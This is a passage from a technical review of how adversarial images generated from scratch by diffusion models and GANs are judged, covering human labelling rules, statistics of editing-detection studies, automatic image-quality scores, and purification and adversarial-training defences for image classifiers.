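A generated image counts as a successful attack only if people accept the intended class and reject the classifier's answer. An image of a burger beside a banana fails because both labels are valid. So does an image of sunglasses that the classifier labels "sunglass". The judges in Brown and colleagues' contest had to apply a similar two-part test.

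Relabelling studies already score classifiers in much this way. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabels the whole validation set, calls such scoring permissive because the classifier gets credit for any valid label. The resulting accuracy can't be compared directly with older figures based on single labels. The rule is stricter for an attacker, because it excludes disagreements that used to count as successes. *When does dough become a bagel?* goes further and merges classes that overlap or contain one another. Merging makes sense for the overlapping sunglasses classes, but not for two dog breeds that an expert can tell apart.

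New labels still leave some uncertainty. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* used trained annotators and showed them related classes together, which avoids the main flaw of the original procedure. But the annotators all had a European background and were not experts in specialised fields such as animal species, and suggestions from models may have influenced their choices.

The original labels also affect the generator, because a diffusion model that takes ImageNet class labels learns what each class looks like from the training images, including the mislabelled ones. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* reports a test in which models' predictions matched the labels of about 90% of the training images. Some of the other 10% must be model errors, but some are probably wrong labels. If a class contains many mislabelled images, the generator may produce something that people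 would not call by the class's name. A classifier trained on the same labels may then assign the requested class. The classifier is wrong by human standards and the image belongs to Aᵤ, but the attack's success rate doesn't include it.

### How many people have to agree?

People sometimes disagree even about a clear picture, so we need a rule for combining their answers into one human label. Song and colleagues used the majority vote of five workers, while the proposed contest required every judge to agree. These rules can give very different results. In the table, we assume that five people answer independently.

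| Share of people who would choose the intended class | Chance of a majority | Chance of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |

A majority vote works even when some judges answer carelessly. If one person in ten clicks the wrong button at random, a clear picture still passes 99% of the time. Adding judges makes the result more reliable. With 101 judges, a picture that 60% of people would assign to the intended class passes about 98% of the time. The rule also suits many real attacks, because someone who uploads a prohibited picture needs most viewers to recognise it and loses little if a few don't.

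When five people judge an image by majority vote, one that passes by three votes to two counts as much as one that everybody recognises. If two in five people see the same class as the classifier, it is hard to justify calling the classifier's answer an error. A majority is even weaker evidence when there are only two classes, because five people guessing at random would produce a majority for the intended class half the time.

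Requiring unanimity removes most of these doubtful pictures. If half of all people see a 3 and the other half see an 8, the picture has a 50% chance of getting a majority vote for 3, but only a 3% chance of a unanimous one. This matters most when a single image can decide the outcome, as in the contest, where one valid mistake would defeat a defence. The stricter rule is also little burden to an attacker if the generator can supply thousands of candidates, since they can discard any picture that raises doubts.

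Requiring the judges to be unanimous makes the result depend on how many there are. A picture that 90% of people would label as intended passes 73% of the time with three judges, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Adding judges therefore lowers the success rate for the same pictures, when it should make the measurement more precise. Unanimity also favours easy pictures. A classifier that fails on partly hidden objects may seem better than it is, because a few judges will miss those objects too and the pictures won't count.

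The third option is to keep the whole distribution of people's answers. If 60% of people see a 3 and 40% see an 8, a classifier that gives the two digits similar probabilities matches those answers much better than one that is 99% confident in 8. If the first classifier puts 8 even slightly ahead, both output 8, and comparing their outputs with a single human label can't distinguish them. The distribution can also show damage that a majority vote hides. If an unguided picture gets 98% of the votes for its intended class and the guided version gets 70%, the attack has changed what people see, although both pictures would usually pass a majority vote.

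The votes collected by Song and colleagues suggest that differences in clarity between images matter. All five workers agreed on about half of the images. If every image had been equally clear, with each worker having an 87% chance of choosing the intended class, the workers would have been unanimous on half of the images, and 98% would have passed by majority. On MNIST, only 85% to 89% passed. The set must therefore have included both clear images and images that most workers did not assign to the intended class, which an average level of agreement would not show.

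A distribution requires many more answers. An observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with five votes, and still about 5 points with 100 votes. Researchers who want to report a single success rate also have to choose a cut-off. None of the from-scratch attacks described so far used a full distribution to score its images, although Song and colleagues published a chart of how many workers agreed.

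Judges can also disagree about a clear image because they don't know the classes well enough. Untrained judges might split evenly between two terrier breeds on a photograph that is clear to a breeder, and more votes from the same group wouldn't settle the breed. The relevant judges are people familiar with the class, such as drivers for a stop sign or people who know dogs for a dog breed.

The safest standard for claiming that a particular image fools a classifier is unanimous agreement among a stated number of competent judges. A majority vote is more practical for measuring a success rate over many images, as long as the researchers also publish the vote split. In both cases, judges should say whether the image shows the intended class and whether the classifier's answer is acceptable.

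## How is the label of a generated image checked?

Human judges can settle what an image shows only if researchers ask them to name its class. In many human evaluations of adversarial images, researchers instead asked whether the image looked like a real photograph or whether someone had altered it. The answers to those questions don't reliably show which class a judge would choose.

Suppose an attacker requests a burger and the generator produces a sharp, natural picture of a banana. People would say the picture looks real and unedited, but it is a label flip. If the generator instead produced a burger with a purple bun, people would suspect editing but still call it a burger, so the attack would succeed if the classifier called it something else.

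*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) gives two of these questions the same name. Its attack, AdvPP, alters existing images. On MNIST, five annotators said which digit each adversarial image showed, and an image passed if they chose the original digit. On ImageNet, annotators saw a photograph beside its adversarial version and were asked which one a computer had modified. The adversarial image passed if they chose the photograph.

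The results of both tests appear in rows labelled "Human Anno.", where AdvPP has 92.6% on MNIST and between 25.4% and 31.2% on ImageNet, depending on the attack's strength. The ImageNet figures come from the second test, on which an undetectable alteration would score about 50%. They don't show that people failed to recognise the photographs, because nobody measured whether the ImageNet pictures kept their class. Natural Color Fool, an attack that recolours parts of a photograph, scored only 2.6%, although changing the colour of a bus, for example, does not change its class.

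### Six attacks rated for signs of editing

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier human studies of unrestricted attacks, including those by Song and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, don't support statistical conclusions. They designed a stricter procedure for asking people whether an image has been altered, and used it to test six attacks with 346 participants in total.

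They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and admitted only those who had reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Participants then had to read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake. After that, they took a comprehension check, where they had to find the edited photograph in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing would pass this check about 11% of the time.

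Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, five failed later attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some who failed the colour test were careless rather than colour-blind, because many reported a digit on a plate that had none.

The remaining participants each rated 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Of these, 50 were unaltered ImageNet photographs, 50 came from the attack being tested, and six were attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Participants who failed two of the six checks were excluded.

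Fazlija and colleagues chose their sample size using their first three experiments, which had 74, 61 and 61 participants. From each, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 people and calculated each group's mean ratings. These means had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.04 points, so they recruited 50 people for each later experiment. The mean rating of unaltered photographs varied most in the first experiment, where it averaged 0.92 but ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, so they set their tolerance at 0.2 points.

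These simulations understate the uncertainty. If each group contains 50 different people, any two groups drawn from the same 61 share at least 39 members, so their means can't differ much. Correcting for this overlap suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06 between the means of new groups of 50. The tolerance is also based on the noise in the ratings, not on a judgement about how much visible editing matters. It would allow one altered image in 20 to drop from "definitely real" to "definitely modified".

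An ordinary significance test can't show that altered and unaltered images look equally real, because a small study may miss a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Let D be the mean rating of unaltered images minus that of altered ones. They ran one test to rule out that D is below −0.2 and another to rule out that it is above 0.2. The attack passes only if both tests succeed.

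Suppose D is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which lies within the tolerance, so the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the attack would fail the equivalence test because the true difference could exceed 0.2. The actual analysis also used a statistical model to account for each participant seeing a different random selection of images.

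All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Classifier fooled | Mean rating, unaltered | Mean rating, altered | Difference D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |

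The first three attacks change colours and the other three use diffusion models. Even AdvPP's difference is more than five times the tolerance, so uncertainty about the exact limit doesn't matter here. The ranking of AdvPP, cAdv and Natural Color Fool also agrees with the paired test by Zhang and colleagues. The attack that fooled the classifier most often was the easiest for people to notice.

The alterations were easier to spot than they might be elsewhere, because participants had just studied examples of editing and half of the test images were altered. The attacked classifier was also an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes than an undefended one would. Fazlija and colleagues mention this as a possible reason some pictures looked worse than those in the attacks' original papers.

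Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example by three conditions. The label people most often give the altered image must match the original's label, the classifier must give the altered image a different label, and the image must pass the test for signs of editing. The definition also assumes that the original has exactly one correct label and that the classifier labels it correctly. It explicitly excludes images made from scratch, which have no original.

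The participants rated signs of editing but never named a class, so the experiment didn't test the first condition even for altered photographs. This matters most for ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble their originals. The rating procedure could be used on from-scratch images, since it compares the averages of two sets and participants don't need to see an image beside its original. But it would measure whether the generated pictures pass for ImageNet photographs, so a realistic picture that clearly shows a different class from its intended label would pass easily.

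### What people saw in the generated images

Kollovieh and colleagues asked 60 people on Prolific to label each of 200 images as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or "Other / I don't know". The majority vote of all 60 decided each image's human label.

| Images (50 of each kind) | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs altered by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
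| Generated without guidance | 94% | 94% |
| Generated with guidance, misclassified images only | 0% | 70% |

The unguided images are a control for how often the diffusion model draws unclear pictures. People rejected only 6% of them, compared with 30% of the guided images, so the attack probably caused most of the rejections. People accepted 94% of the altered photographs, so the label was much less reliable when the attack generated the whole image.

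But the drop from 94% to 70% is partly due to how the images were selected. Kollovieh and colleagues kept only the guided images that the classifier got wrong, which favours images that show the wrong class, and they did not filter the unguided images this way. To separate the effect of guidance from that of selection, they would have needed a baseline of unguided images that the classifier also got wrong, like the one Dunn and colleagues used for a GAN.

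The number of images also limits the result. People accepted 35 of 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Having 60 judges makes each image's label more reliable, but 50 images are still a small sample of what the attack generates. Participants also saw the adversarial images before the clean controls, so they had more practice by the time they judged the controls.

Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with Song and colleagues' GAN search in a small study on MNIST. Twenty people each looked at 50 digits from each attack, five per class, and marked label flips in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN search and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff.

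This large difference changes how the attacks compare. On one of the undefended digit classifiers, AdvDiff had an attack success rate of 94.2% and the GAN search 88.5%. If the judged pictures were typical of those that fooled this classifier, at most about 85% of AdvDiff's images and 51% of the GAN search's would be valid errors. The gap between the two attacks would grow from six percentage points to 34. The true percentages could be lower, because participants looked for flipped labels and may not have marked digits that were merely unreadable.

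However, the absolute rates are doubtful. Participants asked to find flipped labels know that some images are wrong, and they must know the intended class to recognise a flip. The study included no unattacked digits, so we can't tell how many false alarms this caused. In Song and colleagues' own experiments, majority votes rejected at most about 15% of MNIST images, far less than 42.5%, although the attacked classifiers and the implementation of the attack were different. Dai and colleagues add in their supplement that flipped labels were "harder to identify" in AdvDiff's images, which could mean that there were fewer of them or that people missed more.

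Dai and colleagues report no human labels for ImageNet. Collins and colleagues used ImageNet classes when they checked NatADiff, but they gave people too few options to reveal which other object they saw.

### Scores for a whole set of images

Human labels take time and money, so researchers often report automatic scores instead. Dai and colleagues report such scores for ImageNet under the heading "True ASR for UAEs", where ASR means attack success rate. They expect label flips and distorted images to show up as lower image quality.

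| Generator and attack | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN, no attack | 41.9 | 26.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SAGAN, GAN search | 52.8 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| BigGAN, no attack | 19.3 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| BigGAN, GAN search | 25.4 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Latent diffusion, no attack | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Latent diffusion, AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
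| Latent diffusion, AdvDiff targeted | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Latent diffusion, AdvDiff untargeted | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

To calculate **FID**, a program passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and records the network's internal features. It summarises each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of these features. The score is

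FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

The FID formula doesn't use the requested labels. Suppose a generator draws 50 perfect bananas when asked for burgers, and 50 perfect burgers when asked for bananas. Every label is wrong, but the FID is the same as if every label were right, because the set of 100 images is the same. Calculating FID separately for each requested class would expose the swap, but each class would then need many images.

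FID rose by just under a third with both the BigGAN attack and targeted AdvDiff. Kollovieh and colleagues note that FID stayed low with ScoreAG at a guidance scale of 0.125, but people rejected 30% of the misclassified images at that scale.

FID-like scores can also fail to measure whether people notice an attack. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a similar distance for their six attacks, using features from a newer network, DINOv2. Natural Color Fool, whose edits people noticed most easily, had the best score, 147, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865. When they combined eight automatic measures, the resulting ranking was almost the reverse of the ranking from people.

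Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. The distance tends to be larger when it is estimated from fewer images, and the comparison used only successful attacks. Judging by the success rates, Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 images and AdvPP only about 240. SemanticAdv had the second-fewest images and the second-worst distance, 1,329. These results therefore don't prove that the measure is biased towards badly recoloured photographs, but they do show that it can't replace people's ratings in such a comparison.

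The **Inception Score** uses the Inception network's class probabilities. If p(c | x) is the probability of class c for image x, and p(c) is the average of that probability over all images, then

Inception Score = exp(average over x of Σ p(c | x) · log(p(c | x) / p(c))).

The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Suppose half the images are burgers and half are bananas. If the network is 99% confident in the right class each time, the score is 1.89, close to the maximum of 2 for two classes. The score is still 1.89 if the network swaps the two labels with the same confidence, because it doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct.

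The attack can also fool the network that calculates the Inception Score. If a slight pattern in each image lowers the network's confidence from 99% to 60%, the score drops to 1.02, even though people may see no change. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that how well an attack transfers to this network heavily affects the score. Targeted AdvDiff fooled Inception-v3, the version that researchers normally use for the score, only 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the BigGAN attack and 42.7% for untargeted AdvDiff. Targeted AdvDiff also lost the smallest share of its Inception Score. This may be because its images are better or because they transfer less well to the scoring network.

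**Precision and recall** also compare images by their features. The program draws a ball around each real image, just large enough to reach, say, its fifth nearest neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images. A generated picture unlike any real image lowers precision, but a clear picture of a banana generated in place of a burger still counts as precise because it lies close to real bananas.

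Precision fell from 0.95 to 0.81 when Dai and colleagues attacked BigGAN, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 under targeted AdvDiff. This suggests that the GAN search produced more distorted images. Dai and colleagues also read the rise in BigGAN's recall, from 0.21 to 0.35, as a sign of label flips. A simpler explanation is that BigGAN's unattacked images covered little of the variety in real photographs, and a search that moves to unusual latent vectors can increase variety without changing any label.

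SAGAN's results also contradict the idea that precision measures valid success. Its precision rose from 0.50 to 0.58 under attack, which would mean the attack improved the pictures, but its FID got worse.

### Scores for a single image

**LPIPS and SSIM** compare an image with a reference. An image generated from scratch has no original, so researchers need a substitute, and the obvious one is the unguided image from the same starting noise. If people have labelled that image and the guided image is almost identical, the guided image probably has the same label. This could work for AdvDiff, whose targeted images nearly match their references, although Tramèr and colleagues showed that even small changes sometimes alter what people see.

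A large distance is harder to interpret, since a burger seen from another angle is still a burger. The BigGAN attack's images were far from their references, scoring 0.50 on LPIPS and 0.32 on SSIM. Yet the attack did almost as well as AdvDiff on BRISQUE, which measures visible distortion without a reference. Dai and colleagues take this combination as further evidence of label flips. A flip would produce a clear picture with different content, but the scores don't distinguish a change of class from a change of composition alone.

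Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures of this kind with people's ratings of signs of editing. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3, and for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA the correlation was near zero. There is little reason to trust a measure that predicts these ratings so poorly to judge an image's class, which is harder.

**An auxiliary classifier** at least tests the relevant property, which is whether the image shows the intended class. Researchers give the image to this second classifier and accept it if the output is that class. However, classifiers share weaknesses, so an image that fools many of them will often fool the auxiliary classifier too and be rejected, even though these are the most interesting adversarial images.

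Suppose 100 images fool the victim classifier, and people would accept 70 as valid and reject 30. If the auxiliary classifier accepts 50 of the 70 and three of the 30, then 50 of the 53 images it accepts are valid, so it works well as a filter for finding valid attacks. But using its acceptance rate to estimate the share of attacks that are valid gives 53%, far below the true 70%. Researchers could correct the estimate by having people label a random sample of the images, which would show how often the auxiliary classifier wrongly accepts or rejects one.

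**CLIP similarity** works in the same way, but compares the image with a written class name. A picture of a burger beside a banana can match "burger" well, so a check against only the intended class will miss the second object. ImageNet-D showed that CLIP also fails on images that people recognise easily. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the check isn't independent of the generator, which uses CLIP's text encoder to encode its prompts. If both associate "crane" with the machine, CLIP may confirm a picture of a machine when the intended class was the bird.

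**A vision-language model** can answer a question about an image in words. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a cheap replacement for their human participants. They gave it the same instructions and had it rate 2,966 unaltered photographs and 6,924 altered ones, each in a separate request. Rating one attack's images would cost at most about $5, compared with about $293 for a full study with people.

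GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 95.8% of the unaltered photographs. It gave a negative rating to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from each of the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but to only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as real (0.50), while people rated them as modified (−0.52). GPT-4o was least reliable on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect.

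This experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4o would recognise the class, because GPT-4o was asked only about editing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might do better. Researchers would have to compare any model's labels with people's on images from the attack itself, because the attack selects unusual images that even a model that is accurate on ordinary photographs may also misclassify.

### A protocol for checking labels

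These results suggest that, to check the labels of a from-scratch attack, researchers should pair every guided image with an unguided control generated from the same starting noise and for the same class, and mix the two kinds at random. They can then measure how often the generator produces the wrong thing, how often the victim classifier errs without an attack, and how often people reject an unattacked image. Kollovieh and colleagues included unguided images in their human study, and Dunn and colleagues used an unattacked GAN. Most of the success rates for diffusion attacks lack such a control.

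The controls must come from the same study as the generated images. In the experiments by Fazlija and colleagues, the mean rating of unaltered photographs ranged from 0.59 to 1.03, depending on which attack's images participants saw alongside them. People who see many strange pictures may become less sure of ordinary ones, which could also affect the class labels they assign.

People should also label the images blind, seeing one at a time without knowing the intended class or the classifier's output. They should be able to answer "none of these", "several of these" or "unsure". A full list of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is impractical, so researchers could instead offer the intended class, the classifier's answer and a few similar classes, in random order.

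Song and colleagues' workers chose from all the classes or "N/A". Kollovieh and colleagues offered an "Other / I don't know" option, which covers both unfamiliar and unclear objects. Neither group describes an option to choose several classes, though some studies that relabelled ImageNet accept more than one label per image. Lin and colleagues did not label their images blind.

SCOOTER's screening would need little change for generated images. Participants could practise on clear examples of the classes and on pictures that show none of them, instead of finding edited photographs. ImageNet-D already screened its workers in a similar way.

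Once each image has a few competent judges, adding images is usually better than adding judges. Kollovieh and colleagues collected 3,000 judgements on their 50 guided images. With five judges per image, the same number of judgements could cover 600 images and would reduce the margin of error on a 70% rate from about 13 percentage points to four. SCOOTER participants took six to eight seconds per image on average. At seven seconds per image and £9 an hour, 3,000 judgements would cost about £53, or £105 with an equal number of controls, plus the cost of screening.

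Equivalence testing would suit this question as well. Researchers who claim that guidance doesn't change the class of an image could set a limit in advance, such as a drop of five percentage points in the share of images that people assign to the intended class. If the true share were 94% both with and without guidance, they would need nearly 400 images of each kind for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. To isolate the effect of guidance, they would need to include the guided images that failed to fool the victim classifier.

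Researchers should publish the votes for each image so that others can apply a stricter rule than a majority. Fazlija and colleagues released the individual ratings with their images. Song and colleagues published only a chart of agreement, and Kollovieh and colleagues published only the share of majority votes that were correct.

The main figure should be the valid success rate over all generated images. If 900 of 1,000 guided images fool the classifier and people confirm the intended class in 630 of them, the attack success rate is 90% but the valid success rate is 63%. If 40 of 1,000 unguided controls are valid errors, guidance raised the valid success rate from 4% to 63%. Lin and colleagues count valid successes over all their searches, while Song and colleagues leave out abandoned searches. The 70% reported by Kollovieh and colleagues covers only images that had already fooled the classifier,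 so we'd have to multiply it by the attack success rate at the same guidance scale to get the valid success rate.

Attacks are easier to compare if they all preserve the class about equally often. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues adjusted each attack until roughly 90% of its images still showed the original digit before comparing how often the attacks fooled the classifiers. PGD fooled the adversarially trained classifier 25.3% of the time. AdvPP reached 100%, but its program had discarded the images that failed. The same adjustment would work for from-scratch attacks, with the intended class in place of the original digit. It would stop an attack from gaining an advantage by changing what the picture shows.

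## Which defences work against images made from scratch?

Label flips distort results more for defended classifiers than for undefended ones. A good defence corrects the valid errors but not the flips, so flips make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

Dai and colleagues tested AdvDiff on ImageNet against several defences. The table shows how often the attacked classifier's prediction differed from the requested class. For comparison, they applied AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, to clean images from the same diffusion model.

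| Defence | AutoAttack | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 95.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (ResNet-50) | 56.2% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| DiffPure, purification by a diffusion model | 22.2% | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 38.9% | 47.6% | 82.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 20.6% | 17.4% | 56.8% |
| Fewer colour levels | 19.8% | 15.8% | 52.6% |

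Dai and colleagues apparently attacked the undefended network and purified the images with DiffPure afterwards, without adapting the attack to DiffPure. They describe the images in their longer table of defences as "ResNet50 examples", and the DiffPure figures for AdvDiff there match those in the main table. An attacker who knew about the purifier might do better.

AdvDiff doesn't say whether the attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 used new images generated against it or reused images made against another network. New images seem likely, because the images AdvDiff generated against ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained Inception network only 19.4% of the time. But the same images fooled a network trained with AdvProp, another method that uses adversarial images, 89.7% of the time, so we can't rule out reuse.

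Nobody checked whether people would give these ImageNet pictures the requested label, so the table can show that AdvDiff's disagreements with the requested class survive adversarial training and DiffPure more often than AutoAttack's do, but not how many of them are valid errors.

### Adversarial training on small perturbations

Adversarial training should help if a generated image is a slightly altered version of one that the classifier would label correctly, but it may not help if the image shows, for example, a burger unlike any in the training set.

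AdvDiff's 92.4% success rate is surprising because its targeted images nearly match their references. A high error rate on unattacked images can't explain it alone. If AutoAttack never corrected an existing error, the trained network misclassified at most 56.2% of the clean generated images. Even if the error rate was that high, AdvDiff changed the outcome for about 83% of the images the network had classified correctly.

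AdvDiff may have exceeded 8/255 at some pixels while leaving the overall picture nearly unchanged. Label flips are another possible explanation, because a robust classifier ignores many faint patterns and the guidance may have to draw visible features of the target class before the prediction changes. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 28% of the successful attacks on their robust classifier invalid, even within a limit of 8/255.

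Kollovieh and colleagues found a similar weakness with edited photographs. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers classified 68% to 72% of images correctly under a strong targeted perturbation attack, but only 39% to 48% under ScoreAG.

### Purification by a diffusion model

DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), cleans an image before the classifier receives it. It adds noise up to an intermediate diffusion step, then runs the diffusion model in reverse to produce a clean image. The noise should mask a small perturbation, while the model restores details typical of natural images. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the object.

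A simplified calculation shows what survives. Describe one feature of an image by a number x, which varies among natural images with mean 0 and variance v. If the feature follows a normal distribution and the diffusion model has learned it perfectly, purification turns x on average into

αₖv / (αₖv + 1 − αₖ) · x.

Let αₖ be 0.8. For a pixel pattern that natural images hardly ever contain, with v = 0.0001, the factor is 0.0004, so the pattern practically disappears. A feature that varies a lot, such as the colour of a bun, might have v = 1. The factor is then 0.8, so most of the feature remains.

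Purification may fail on an image that is already likely under the diffusion model. Purification pulls unusual images towards natural ones, but a from-scratch attack can produce an image that already looks natural. A burger with an unusually yellow bun has nothing for the model to remove, even if the yellow causes the misclassification.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, pictures between 1.5 and 2.5 are valid errors and those above 2.5 are label flips. With αₖ = 0.8, purification turns a picture at 2.0 into a random picture with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. About 50% of the purified pictures are still valid errors, and 7% become label flips.

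The results for AdvDiff's two versions fit this account. The targeted version, whose images are closest to their references, loses more than half of its successes to DiffPure. The untargeted version changes the images more and loses only about a quarter. Label flips would produce the same difference, though, because purification doesn't change which object an image shows, so a flipped image still counts as a success. In Dai and colleagues' MNIST study, participants marked about 10% of AdvDiff's digits as flipped. If the ImageNet rate were the same and every flip survived purification, flips would account for about a quarter of the targeted version's 41.6% success rate after DiffPure.

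Huang and Tang measured a much smaller effect. In their tests, apparently on Inception-v3, DiffPure reduced AdvDiff's success rate by 20.4 percentage points, from 91.4% to 71.0%, while PGD's fell by 51.2 points. The success rate of their own attack, ScoreAdv, fell by 18.7 points, though they seem to have run it with reference photographs. In both papers, purification worked better against perturbation attacks than against AdvDiff. The size of its effect on AdvDiff differed between the papers, perhaps because they used different victim classifiers and attack settings.

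### Attackers who know about the purifier

How well DiffPure appears to work depends heavily on what the attacker knows. When Kollovieh and colleagues hid the purifier from the attacker, a CIFAR-10 classifier kept about 88% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. The original DiffPure evaluation let the attacker compute gradients through the purifier, which lowered the same type of network's accuracy to 70.64%. A stronger method, *DiffAttack* (2023, not the photograph-editing attack of the same name), lowered it to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar drop, from 71.29% to 45.83%.

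These were all perturbation attacks. Someone generating images from scratch could also add the purifier's gradients to the guidance, but may not need to. With a copy of the purifier and the victim classifier, they can generate ordinary AdvDiff images and keep those that still fool the victim after purification. At a success rate of 41.6%, each success takes an average of about 2.4 images, or 22 seconds of generation at the speed that Dai and colleagues report, plus purification time. The attacker would still have to discard label flips, and because DiffPure adds random noise, an image that fools the victim once may not do so again.

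### Newer defences

Dai, who led the work on AdvDiff, worked with Wang and colleagues on a purifier designed for both perturbation and from-scratch attacks (*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, 2025). The purifier first blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. A diffusion model trained to sharpen images then restores the detail, starting from noise and using the blurred image as a guide. The method assumes that adversarial images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so small pixel changes can correct the answer. It also assumes that the object's overall shape still shows its proper class.

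| Purifier, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 95.4% | 21.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 96.2% | 23.2% |
| New purifier | 96.8% | 34.0% |
| New purifier, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 37.7% |

The best version still misclassifies more than 60% of the attacked images, judged by the requested label, whereas it classifies 85.6% correctly under AutoAttack. The unattacked accuracies in the table are higher than those for CIFAR-10 photographs in the same paper, so they probably come from unguided generated images. If so, they provide the control that most ImageNet comparisons lack, and the generator's ordinary mistakes explain little of the drop in accuracy.

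The tests may also overstate the purifier's robustness. In the adaptive perturbation attacks, the attacker received gradients through the diffusion model but not through the blurring step, which blocks them. A stronger attacker could replace that step with a similar one that lets gradients through.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models during training instead, so they don't slow the classifier down afterwards. It adds diffusion-generated images to adversarial training and aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the paper defines robustness in terms of imperceptible perturbations, so the gain may not extend to attacks that generate images from scratch.

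### Training on generated adversarial images

A defender can also run the from-scratch attack and add its images to the training data with the requested labels. Dai and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 1,000 AdvDiff images per digit.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Ordinary digits | Under PGD | Under AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| With PGD images | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |
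| With AdvDiff images | 99.2% | 16.8% | about 32% |

Each kind of training helped most against its own attack, but the gain was much smaller against AdvDiff than against PGD. Dai and colleagues say this is because PGD starts from a fixed set of images, while AdvDiff can start from unlimited random noise patterns. Label flips count as classifier errors in these accuracies, so if 10% of the attacked digits were flips, a perfect classifier would score only 90%.

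Poursaeed and colleagues had better results with StyleGAN. Training the classifier on their adversarial images raised its accuracy on ordinary LSUN pictures from 88.9% to 89.5%, and on adversarial pictures from zero to 78.4%. For faces, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2% on ordinary pictures and from zero to 83.6% on adversarial ones.

Poursaeed and colleagues manipulated images that StyleGAN had already generated and kept only those that fooled the classifier within ten steps. This limits how far an image can move from its original class, so the gain may not carry over to attacks that steer the whole generation process. The gains on ordinary images are only about half a percentage point, and they don't compare these gains with those from training on unattacked StyleGAN images, which might help just as much.

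The adversarial accuracies probably overstate the protection too. Both classifiers seem to have been tested on the same images, which the attack built to fool the original classifier. A real attacker would search again using the new classifier's gradients, and Dunn and colleagues' generator kept succeeding when they retrained it this way.

### What label flips do to the training data

If an image generated as a burger looks like a banana (a label flip), training on it with the requested label teaches the classifier to call a banana a burger. Based on ScoreAG's human study, if a defender added 10,000 of ScoreAG's successful from-scratch images to the training set with their requested labels, most people would reject the labels of about 3,000.

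These wrong labels may do more harm than random ones because they concentrate where the attack pushes its images. In the one-dimensional example, training on valid errors would move the classifier's boundary from 1.5 towards the correct value of 2.5, but training on label flips would push it past 2.5, so the classifier would start to miss real members of the target class.

Repeating the process could make the data worse, because the generator's mistakes make up a larger share of the disagreements as the classifier improves. A defender who keeps collecting disagreements would eventually train mostly on wrong labels.

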